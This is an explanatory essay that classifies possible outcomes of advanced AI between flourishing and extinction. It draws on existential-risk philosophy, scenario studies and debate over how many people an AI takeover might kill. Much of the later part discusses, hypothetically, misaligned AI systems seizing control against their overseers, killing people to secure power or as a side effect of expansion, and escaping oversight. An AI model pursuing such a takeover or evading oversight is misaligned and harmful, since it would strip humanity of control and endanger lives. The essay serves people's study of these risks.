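# Outcomes of Advanced AI Between Flourishing and Extinction

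## The terms needed to compare AI futures

Researchers take seriously several futures in which humanity neither flourishes nor dies out, though debate about advanced artificial intelligence often considers only those two outcomes. AI systems might take control of civilisation and leave people alive. People might gradually lose influence as AI replaces them at work and in government. A small group might use AI to rule everyone else. Societies might lose much of their ability to work out what is true, or a disaster might wreck civilisation without preventing its eventual recovery. These are middle outcomes, meaning futures that are clearly worse than flourishing and either clearly better than human extinction or different in kind from it. The terms for comparing them come mostly from moral philosophy, particularly work on the long-term future.

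One possible future is hard to classify as a success or a failure. A century from now, people are healthy and rich, and nobody has to work, but they have no say in anything that matters. AI systems run the economy, the courts and the armed forces. Elections still take place, but their results change nothing important.

AI futures can be compared by how good they are, how permanent they are, and who controls them. Consider a world that AI systems run and in which people live well. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go may call this world a triumph, while someone who values self-government will see a serious loss. Permanence matters to both, because people can correct the arrangement's flaws only if they can take back control. The AI systems might have seized power, people might have handed it over, or the systems might be following the orders of a few hundred humans. An ordinary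 resident might not be able to tell these cases apart, but preventing each would take different measures. Goodness, permanence and control vary independently. For example, a dictatorship can be pleasant and permanent, a collapse can be terrible and brief, and a free society can keep making bad choices forever.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

"Extinction", used without a qualifier, means the death of every human. It does not mean the end of all intelligence that began on Earth, because AI systems could survive.

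Existential catastrophe is a broader idea than extinction. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that could end Earth-originating intelligent life too early or bring about "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe is what happens if such a risk is realized. The paper rates risks by scope, from a single person to nearly all future generations, and by severity, from barely noticeable to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Existential risks rank highest on both.

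Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes. He defines each in terms of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives and never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse for good, level off, or go through collapse and recovery again and again.
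- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". It achieves only a small part of the value it could have achieved, and nobody can feasibly put that right later.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them permanently.

"Humanity" in this list stands for Earth-originating intelligent life, so Bostrom's extinction class is narrower than the death of every human being.

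The rich and powerless world could count as flawed realisation if it lasts. Bostrom gives a more extreme example, in which machines replace biological intelligence but lack consciousness, leaving a wealthy civilisation with arguably nobody there to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom concedes that an observer can identify extinction and stagnation from the facts alone, whereas identifying flawed realisation and subsequent ruination requires a judgement about value. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the powerless world and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

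The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, uses a shorter definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and sorts catastrophes by what becomes permanent. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves one without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation is intact "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". The powerless world fits Bostrom's flawed realisation better than it fits this last description, because its people would not call it terrible, and whatever is wrong with it is visible mainly by comparison with what they could have had.

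By either definition, extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example of catastrophe without extinction. A misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people and with aims they did not intend, might take control and create a future of almost no value, yet conserve *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas. The catastrophe would be the loss of nearly everything humans could have achieved.

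The case against sufficiency depends on what succeeds humans. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that replacing humans with another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the new beings have the properties that made humans matter, which Greaves takes to be intelligence and sentience. Even an AI without sentience might create large numbers of beings with good lives. The argument concerns only long-run value, so it does not make killing eight billion people acceptable. Anyone who gives special weight to the human species will resist it.

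Greaves gives another reason not to base the whole concept on extinction. Some ethical views, such as those that put far more weight on reducing suffering than on adding happiness, do not treat extinction as enormously bad. People who hold these views may still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a disaster, and need a word for it.

Greaves's preferred definition replaces "potential" with expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An existential catastrophe is then an event that permanently removes a large share of humanity's expected value. In symbols, an event C qualifies if

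E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where E is expected value as things stand, E(C) is expected value if C happens, E(X) is expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α and allows that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. Suppose that E is 0.4, E(X) is 0 and α is one half. An event that cuts expected value to 0.1 is a catastrophe, because the loss of 0.3 exceeds the threshold of 0.2. An event that cuts it to 0.3 is not, even if the loss is permanent and affects everyone who will ever live.

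Two of Greaves's imagined cases show how this definition applies to permanence. In one, a global dictatorship is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. If "potential" meant the best future that is still possible, the takeover would have destroyed none of it, because that future could still happen. Measured by expected value, the takeover has destroyed nearly all of it, which seems right. In the other case, advanced AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. Greaves places the catastrophe at the takeover, and treats any later discovery of the truth as only evidence that it has happened. People can thus live through an irreversible loss while reasonably believing that recovery is near, and the comfortable residents of the powerless world could make the same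 mistake.

### A scale for the value of futures

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, provides a numerical scale for comparing how much better one middle outcome is than another. It assigns a value of 1 to a best feasible future, which is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of the possibilities. It assigns 0 to the extinction of Earth-originating life, which it defines as the human population falling to nothing with no morally valuable successor replacing it. A world in which humans die out and AI systems with good lives carry on may therefore be well above zero.

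Gambles define how much better one future is than another. Future X is twice as good as future Y if a 50-50 gamble between X and extinction in a few hundred years is exactly as good as Y for certain. This is because extinction counts as 0, so the gamble is worth half as much as X. The same method gives a value to any future between extinction and a best feasible future, which counts as 1. For example, a future has a value of 0.8 if it is exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 20 per cent chance of extinction.

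The scale works only for ethical views that can rank every pair of prospects and that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and some reasonable views hold that certain futures can't be compared. It also measures only how good a future is, so a person may think that a gamble has the better expected outcome and still think it wrong to impose the risk on everyone else. Low values are also easy to misread. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* pointed out that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one need not be barren or hollow, since our own world with all its pain removed might score no higher.

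Futures can also have values below zero. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Most people would prefer a painless end to civilisation. It is harder to settle how far below zero such futures go. In one thought experiment, this future is on its way, and a new technology would either end civilisation painlessly beforehand or make the infernotopia ten times larger. If ten times the suffering is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when the chance of the larger infernotopia is below one in ten. Accepting that reasoning at every size means accepting that there is no limit to how bad a future can be.

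A future can be worse than extinction for a time without being an existential catastrophe in the usual sense. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which life returns to normal. This could destroy as much value as extinction would. Greaves excludes this case by requiring that an existential catastrophe be permanent, because the dangers people actually worry about would lower the value of the whole future. Bostrom also mentions states much worse than death, under the label "hellish severity", but sets them aside.

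Ethical theories disagree about how good the same future would be. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill use as a test case a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with war, environmental destruction and most suffering gone. They compare three utilitarian theories. On the unbounded theory, more good lives always add more value. The other two limit how good the world can be, and only one of them also limits how bad it can be.

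| Theory | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling or floor | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ceiling and floor | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ceiling only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The unbounded theory gives the utopia so little value because the utopia's people use the resources of one solar system, while a best feasible future would use those of billions of galaxies. On that theory, a one-in-5,000 chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed utopia. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt the theory. The theory with a ceiling on value but no floor also has the uncomfortable result that a chance of about one in 10,000 of the worst future is enough to cancel a near-certainty of the best.

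These differences can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with a bold one. The cautious option has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, 5 per cent of a near-best future and 5 per cent of extinction. The bold option has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, 20 per cent of extinction and 10 per cent of dystopia. Suppose a near-best future has a value of 1 and the dystopia is the worst feasible future. Under the unbounded theory, the bold option scores 0.6 and the cautious option 0.05. Under the theory with a ceiling and a floor, the cautious option scores 0.77 and the bold option 0.6. With only a ceiling, the cautious option still scores 0.77, but the bold option scores about −999.

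Averaging the three theories' figures would not settle the matter, because nothing guarantees that the distance from 0 to 1 represents the same amount of value on each theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill call it arbitrary to treat these distances as equal, and show that another plausible way of comparing the theories makes the bold option far more attractive. A figure is meaningful only together with the theory it is based on. The powerless world might score 0.8 or close to 0, depending on whether value has a ceiling and how much self-government is worth.

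### Lock-in, disempowerment and trajectory change

Lock-in means entering a state, or a path towards one, that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. The state can be good or bad. A constitution that protected everyone's rights for ever would be a lock-in, as would an unending tyranny. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several decisions that could become permanent after AI with general human-level abilities arrives, including the form of a world government, the legal rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space.

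Disempowerment is the loss of humanity's meaningful influence over the direction of its civilisation, whether or not people survive and prosper. The powerless world is disempowered by definition. It is also a lock-in if people cannot reverse it, and that lock-in is an existential catastrophe if they have lost enough value.

A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is that does not work by altering the probability of existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* separates the two routes with a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. An action that moves P₀ to P₁ and K₀ to K₁ changes expected value by

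(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The left-hand term is the gain from a safer future, and the right-hand term is the gain from a better one. Suppose the probability of avoiding catastrophe, P₀, is 0.8 and the value of a surviving civilisation, K₀, is 0.5. Raising the probability to 0.84 adds 0.02 to expected value. Raising the value of a surviving civilisation to 0.525 instead also adds 0.02. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, so anyone following it would work only on making the future safer. The main defence of the rule is Dichotomy, the claim that likely futures cluster at near-zero or very high value whatever we do.

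The formula measures value relative to catastrophe, so it treats all existential catastrophes as if they had the same value, when they differ greatly. Extinction has a value of 0, permanent but comfortable disempowerment may be somewhat higher, and an infernotopia is far lower. Middle outcomes therefore include both disappointing futures that avoid catastrophe and catastrophes that leave people alive. An action can do lasting good in either case without changing whether a catastrophe occurs. This raises the questions of what people overlook when they sort AI futures into flourishing and extinction, and which actions would improve the prospects across the middle outcomes, including when nobody can tell in advance which of them is coming.

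## How scenario studies classify AI futures

Some lists of possible AI futures describe end states, the conditions in which the world might settle, such as a permanent dictatorship. Others describe paths, the sequences of events that might lead there, such as an arms race. One path can lead to several end states, and several paths can lead to the same one. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) covers paths and end states in separate chapters. One describes how an intelligence explosion, a runaway improvement of AI by AI, might unfold, and the next describes its aftermath over 10,000 years. Several later schemes mix paths and end states.

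### Lists of end states

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes the 12 scenarios in Tegmark's aftermath chapter. Humans disappear in three. In "Conquerors" AI gets rid of people, in "Descendants" AI gently replaces them and they regard it as a worthy heir, and in "Self-destruction" humanity dies by other means before superintelligence arrives. Humans survive in the other nine, but their circumstances vary widely. A "Benevolent Dictator" AI enforces strict rules that most people welcome. A "Protector God" AI makes people happy while hiding so well that many doubt it exists. A "Zookeeper" AI keeps some humans, who lament their fate. In "1984" a human surveillance state permanently bans certain kinds of AI research, and in "Enslaved God" humans confine a superintelligence and use what it produces for good or bad purposes.

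Tegmark intended the 12 scenarios as options to choose from. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) urges readers to ask which future they want instead of what will happen, including whether they want superintelligence at all and who should be in control if it arrives. The scenarios differ mainly on these points and in how people feel about the result. Conn's summaries include little about how each arrangement would come about. The list also has no scenario in which civilisation collapses and recovers, because all its disasters are fatal.

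*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak (2023), sorts AI futures into five scenarios using a short series of branching questions. The format comes from complexity theory, where Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds in 1995, each matching a possible answer to open mathematical questions. If AI progress stalls, the result is "AI-Fizzle", in which AI disappoints people much as nuclear power did. If progress continues, the next question is whether civilisation will recognisably continue. If it does, AI remains a tool. The world is then "Futurama" if the effects are mostly good, and "AI-Dystopia" if AI brings mass surveillance, heavy job losses and a tiny, enriched elite. Where civilisation gives way to AIs that improve themselves and pursue their own goals, the world is "Singularia" if they are benevolent and "Paperclipalypse" if they cause human extinction.

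Impagliazzo's worlds exclude one another, since only one set of conjectures can be true. Aaronson and Barak allow their worlds to mix and to change from one into another. They also accept that some people could call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia, so answering the good-or-bad question at the end of each branch requires a value judgement. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where the world of cyborgs was, Aaronson replied that it belonged under Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one sees such a life as heaven, hell or neither.

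Aaronson and Barak's scheme has its largest gap in the futures where AI is most powerful. If civilisation is no longer recognisable, the scheme repeats the two-outcome view, with only utopia and extinction as possible worlds. It includes no world in which AIs take control and treat people badly but keep them alive.

### Lists of paths

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five scenarios year by year, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate, and in one ending they become too powerful for governments to challenge. The other three scenarios are Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff.

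The think tank behind the stories, the Centre for Future Generations, used morphological analysis, which means listing the main uncertain factors and examining the possible combinations of their values. Its team started with 25 factors that could change major policy choices and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. Each factor had a yes-or-no threshold. "Automated AI R&D", for example, counts as achieved if AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. A "multilateral AI safety agreement" requires a binding framework among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China. The other factors are:

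- economically useful AI agents
- guardrails against misuse
- a method for aligning AI that outstrips human judgement
- a narrow American lead over China
- a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors
- powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download
- escalating rivalry between the United States and China.

Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. The team removed those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into ten narratives. It then revised the narratives with 20 experts who had no direct ties to industry.

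The mix of scenarios depends heavily on which futures the team excluded. It dropped those with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse because they were less relevant to policy, though not unlikely. The share of scenarios that go badly therefore does not show how likely a bad outcome is, and the Centre deliberately assigned no likelihoods. It also left job losses and decisive military advantage off its list of core factors because they follow from other factors. That makes sense for constructing scenarios, but these consequences are much of what distinguishes one middle outcome from another.

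The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) similarly combines six uncertainties, including security, labour displacement and global cooperation, into five scenarios. They range from Slow Burn, in which progress slows, to Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The scenarios assume no intervention by the UK government because officials are meant to test policies against them. They stop at 2030, which is too early to show whether any harm is permanent.

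Lists of possible paths give planners dates and warning signs to compare with events, but a single measure of progress rarely shows which path the world is following. In the Plateau scenario, general-purpose agents still struggle with long-term planning in early 2026. According to the Government Office for Science, by February 2026 leading models could complete, with a success rate of around 50 per cent, software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, up from about four minutes two years earlier. These figures do not refute the scenario, because they cover only software tasks, and in Plateau specialised coding agents do well while general-purpose ones lag. The Office also cautions that the figures do not imply equal autonomy in other kinds of work.

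*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a dispute over scenarios that specify every step. Supporters argue that these scenarios force critics to name the step they find implausible, while sceptics reply that a series of plausible steps can be implausible as a whole. The sceptics' argument is stronger when a scenario has many steps. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has only about a 35 per cent chance of happening.

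### Lists of arguments and beliefs

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, classifies futures by where an argument for disaster fails. The argument's first premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and its second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper discusses four ways that could happen, each with its own difficulty.

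- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough. The difficulty is the pace of recent progress and the talent and money behind it.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. The whole world would have to agree, although every country would gain from continuing.
- Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. Scarce resources and human plans to control AI make a conflict of goals likely.
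- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The more powerful the systems, the more reliable the safeguards need to be.

These four work as layers of protection, and AI destroys humanity only if all of them fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that each later layer fails given that the earlier ones have. If each chance were one half, the result would be 1 in 16. Under this scheme, optimists have to say which layer they are relying on, and their answer affects what they should do. Someone who hopes for a ban should be ready to use AI accidents to win support for one, while someone who hopes for alignment should try to create conditions in which AI systems are content to coexist with people.

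Cappelen and colleagues' scheme gives little detail about what survival would be like. They count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, along with extinction. By their definition, humanity would still survive if AI had political control but people kept a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Rule by a human tyrant with obedient AI would also count as survival, because the AI systems would not have destroyed humanity.

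*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) uses experts' published statements to sort their beliefs into three doctrines. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect the first country or company to build superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over all others. Believers in the extinction doctrine mostly agree with them about the speed of progress but expect humanity to lose control of the superintelligence. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the basic economic and geopolitical order. The boundaries are loose, as Amadori and colleagues concede, and many believers in the dominance doctrine also see a significant chance of catastrophe.

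Two of the headings each group very different outcomes. The extinction doctrine includes predictions that civilisation will collapse or that humans will survive in permanent subjugation. Amadori and colleagues defend the name by arguing that extinction is the most common prediction in this camp and that the others are similar in magnitude and equally irrevocable. The replacement doctrine includes both cures for most diseases and the public's loss of trust in what it sees and hears. Anyone studying outcomes between flourishing and extinction would want to divide both categories.

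### A scheme built around what is lost

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish four results that public debate often runs together.

- Recoverable disruption or catastrophe: humans survive, and they keep or regain a working civilisation and meaningful influence over it.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse: humanity permanently loses the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation, though people may remain alive.
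- Permanent human disempowerment: humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with any realistic way to regain it.
- Human extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.

Sienicki and Sienicki's outcomes depend on whether people are alive, whether civilisation can function, and whether humans have a say in it, while Bostrom's four classes depend on whether humanity reaches technological maturity. Knowing the state of the world at one moment is not enough to tell which outcome has occurred, because two societies with the same losses may have very different chances of recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki also state that the outcomes can overlap and do not cover every possibility.

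They use a simple identity to show why disasters are only part of the risk. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and let E be the event that humanity reaches at least one of the three permanent results. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The right-hand term includes permanent disempowerment that happens gradually, without a catastrophe. Anyone who estimates existential risk only by imagining disasters treats that term's probability as zero.

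Human tyranny is harder to place in this scheme because Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number from 0 to 1 and do not specify how influence is distributed among people. If a few hundred people control everything through AI, humans still direct civilisation, but nearly everyone else has lost all influence.

### Confusing paths with end states

Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an interactive map of AI futures, shows 26 ways in which humans and AI might coexist, arranged by how much control people keep and how well they live. Readers can also overlay eight routes to an AI takeover. The summary below the map includes these routes in its total of 34 plausible futures, but a route leads to an end state and should not count as an additional one. According to the summary, most scenarios involve surrendering control, but this count doesn't measure likelihood because it depends on how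 finely the map divides the possible futures.

The doctrines have a similar problem, since "dominance" describes a path and "extinction" an end state. A country that won the race to superintelligence could rule the world forever, or it could lose control of its AI and cause human extinction. Asking which is more likely, dominance or extinction, therefore treats a possible cause of extinction as an alternative to it.

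Decision trees that sort futures by the events leading to them can obscure an end state. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a tree that branches on whether transformative AI arrives, then whether AI takes over, and then whether its goals are aligned with human flourishing. The tree shows no existential risk from AI on the branch without a takeover. Permanent rule by a small group with obedient AI would fall on that branch, so a reader could add up every path to doom in the tree without considering that outcome.

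### Two hard cases

Two imagined worlds show how far the classification schemes disagree. In one, people live comfortably under a benevolent AI that they cannot remove. In the other, an AI governs one bloc, a small group uses AI to rule a second, and a third is free.

| Scheme | Comfortable life under a benevolent AI | Three blocs, one of them free |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Benevolent Dictator, or Protector God if the AI hides | No matching scenario |
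| Aaronson and Barak | Singularia | A mixture of worlds |
| Özcan and colleagues | No clear place | Arms Race, if it ends in lasting polarisation |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Survival, if people keep their personal autonomy | Survival, on the same condition |
| Amadori and colleagues | Extinction doctrine, as permanent disempowerment | Closest to replacement, because separate states remain |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Permanent disempowerment | Unclear while one bloc is free |

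Scenario studies differ on how to classify a world where people live comfortably under an AI they cannot remove. Aaronson and Barak classify worlds by how well people live, so this one is a utopia in their scheme. Amadori and colleagues classify by who is in control, which places it under the "extinction" doctrine. Sienicki and Sienicki treat people's inability to remove the AI as decisive, since its rule would be a form of delegation if people could vote it out. Tegmark's categories depend partly on how people feel about their situation. If they came to resent their ruler and feel like exhibits, his Benevolent Dictator scenario would begin to resemble his Zookeeper scenario.

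The divided world is hard to classify because most of the schemes give everyone the same fate. The Centre for Future Generations at first assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, and added a lasting, polarised world only after experts suggested it. Even then, none of its nine factors covers whether people inside a bloc are free. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, includes a "multipolar" future, but defines it as one in which no single AI gains a decisive advantage, which doesn't specify how people live.

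Any list of AI futures should include a divided world, in which some blocs remain free and others do not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts in which all of humanity drifts along a single path to disempowerment. It points to existing differences between the United States, China, the European Union and parts of the Middle East, and argues that some paths may lead to public backlash, new constraints on AI or open conflict. A free bloc might also help people elsewhere recover their freedom, or its rivals might overrun it. Until either happens, it is too early to call the loss of freedom in the other blocs permanent.

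### Five middle outcomes

Five middle outcomes cover most of this ground. Four of them are defined by how they come about.

- AI takeover with human survivors: AI systems gain control of civilisation against the will of the people meant to direct them, and leave people alive.
- Gradual disempowerment: people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any seizure of power.
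- Extreme power concentration: a very small group holds unchecked control over everyone else, with AI doing the work that once needed many people's cooperation.
- Degraded collective knowledge: societies lose much of their ability to work out what is true and to make sound decisions together.
- Recoverable catastrophe: a disaster wrecks civilisation, but population, capacity and human agency can return.

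Recoverable catastrophe is the exception, because its definition depends on what happens afterwards, whatever the cause.

The outcomes overlap, and one can lead to another. A public that cannot tell what is true may not notice that it is losing power. A disaster may give a small group the excuse to take emergency powers and keep them, and that group may later lose control of the AI systems it depends on. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly write that dependence on AI may leave people fewer ways to intervene, and that a catastrophe may speed up disempowerment. The divided world could contain several of the outcomes at once, with a different one in each bloc.

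Classifying outcomes by mechanism helps people decide what to do, because they can prevent an outcome only by acting on its causes. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events that kill all or almost all humans by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself. The taxonomy is meant to help humanity avoid each case. Classifying by mechanism is also useful for outcomes that people survive. For example, strict limits on who commands military AI might prevent a coup, but they would do little to stop officials from deferring to a system that usually gives better advice than their colleagues.

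The list has a cost too: because the outcomes overlap, nobody can simply add up their probabilities.

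## AI takeover that leaves people alive

People who talk about AI "doom" may mean that AI systems take control, that a large share of humanity dies, or that everyone dies. AI systems could take control with few deaths, and a takeover that killed billions could still leave survivors. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophy paper on advanced AI, lists several results that would make a takeover a catastrophe: humanity losing control over its future, people losing the standing they need to lead flourishing lives, or human extinction.

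In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that a takeover would, in expectation, kill about 50 per cent of the people alive at the time, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. By takeover he means that misaligned AIs, which no human group controls, seize effectively all power by means other than deals they largely honour. He counts some outcomes as death even if something of the person continues, such as having their brain rewired without consent so that they become a very different person. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures are most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

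### How a takeover could kill people

AIs might kill people to make a takeover more likely to succeed or to remove a threat to it afterwards, especially if they were not powerful enough to ignore human resistance. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them would gain from something like a pandemic.

People might also die as a side effect of industrial growth. AIs that expanded their industry as fast as possible could boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. Greenblatt expects this to kill everyone unless the AIs have some motive to prevent it.

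He thinks deliberate killing for its own sake is less likely. Because humans feature heavily in AI training, an AI might end up with strong preferences about what people should be like and remake them to fit. An AI might also harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them, and that harm could be worse than death.

| Route | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
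| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction die; about 30% of people die in expectation |
| Deliberate killing | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die in expectation, on the same condition |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds 26 points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half. In the discussion below the notes, he later raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent.

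The deaths from the takeover itself are especially hard to estimate. Greenblatt points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Critics reply that coup leaders usually need a population to rule, but an AI would not, so a rogue AI might prefer to release a lethal virus once it had enough robots to manage without people. Greenblatt answers that mass killing early on would provoke a stronger response, while an AI that was already winning could keep accumulating power. Both arguments are plausible, and which one applies depends on how large the AI's advantage is when it acts.

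### Why AIs might spare people

An AI that could reach the resources of many galaxies would give up very little by keeping people alive. Greenblatt estimates that doing so would delay industrial expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. The delay would reduce the resources the AIs could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Even a very slight concern for humans might therefore be enough to keep AIs from killing them in the course of expansion, though it would not stop an AI that needed to kill people to take over.

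Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that such a motive would fail to protect them at about 20 per cent. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. The motive could fail if the AI were too impatient to accept a month's delay, if several AIs were racing each other, or if the AI never acted on such a low priority.

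An AI might keep people alive because of its own values or because of trade. Aliens who cared about humans might offer the AI something in return for keeping them alive. More speculatively, the AI might take part in acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by predicting what the others would do. In the later discussion, Greenblatt gave about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough about humans to keep them alive without trade. If AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome, he put the chance that trade would provide the incentive at about 75 per cent.

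*But why would the AI kill us?* accepts that a population can survive after it stops being useful. Horses did, because some people enjoy having them around. An AI would spare humans too if it preferred having them around to anything else it could make from the same matter, but researchers do not know how to build such an AI.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objects that even if preserving Earth meant giving up only a billionth of the reachable galaxies, that could still be an entire galaxy, and an AI would have other uses for it. Similarly, someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents would spend the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than one per cent of it on apples. Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which an agent will give up a small fraction of what it has, however much that is. He suggests that even fairly utilitarian people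 would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

The main disagreement is over whether AIs would care about humans in the way Greenblatt describes. If they would, the fact that keeping humans alive takes few resources is a strong reason to expect survival. If they instead put each piece of matter to its best use, that fact hardly helps, because humans would have to be the best use of something. Trade raises a similar problem because, as another commenter points out, the highest bidder might want humans in storage or in a zoo, and many people would regard either as little better than death.

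### Whether the death toll would be extreme

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expects either relatively few deaths or nearly total extermination. He assigns a probability of 29 per cent to extinction or the survival of only a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity, 8 per cent to the deaths of between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and 63 per cent to the deaths of fewer than 1 per cent.

Levin's main argument is that people who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately, and would either stop the AI before it had a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to hold and then fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He compares the outcome to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

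The argument works best against the idea that billions would die passively while others lived on undisturbed. It is weaker if AIs gain control so gradually that people have no clear moment to resist. The airliner comparison is weaker still, since plagues and wars have often killed much of a population and left the rest alive.

Unlike Greenblatt's percentages, Levin's do not seem to be conditional on takeover. They imply that about a third of humanity dies on average, yet Levin puts expected deaths given a takeover at around 89 per cent. The figures fit if the 63 per cent covers futures without a takeover. Takeover then has a 37 per cent chance, and 29 of those 37 points, or 78 per cent, are for extinction or a captive remnant. On this reading, Levin gives almost no chance to a takeover that spares nearly everyone, an outcome that Greenblatt's argument about what sparing people would require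 makes plausible.

An expected death toll cannot settle such a disagreement, because very different distributions can have the same average. If a takeover is certain to kill half of humanity, expected deaths are 50 per cent of the population and the chance of extinction is zero. If it has an even chance of killing everyone or no one, expected deaths are the same, but the chance of extinction is 50 per cent. Greenblatt's estimate also has the same average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. Someone deciding whether to stock shelters or prepare for reconstruction needs to know which distribution is closest to the truth.

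Levin's grouping also hides a middle outcome, in which a small number of people survive as captives. Almost as many people would die as in extinction, but the captives might have descendants, and their lives could be good or terrible.

### What a future run by misaligned AI is worth

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue that such a future would be worth almost nothing. They would welcome a universe full of strange minds, including artificial ones. But they think a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. They argue that most possible minds do not value variety, so an AI in sole control would probably use up the resources that other civilisations need. In a parable by Soares, an AI fills the galaxies with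 elaborate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch.

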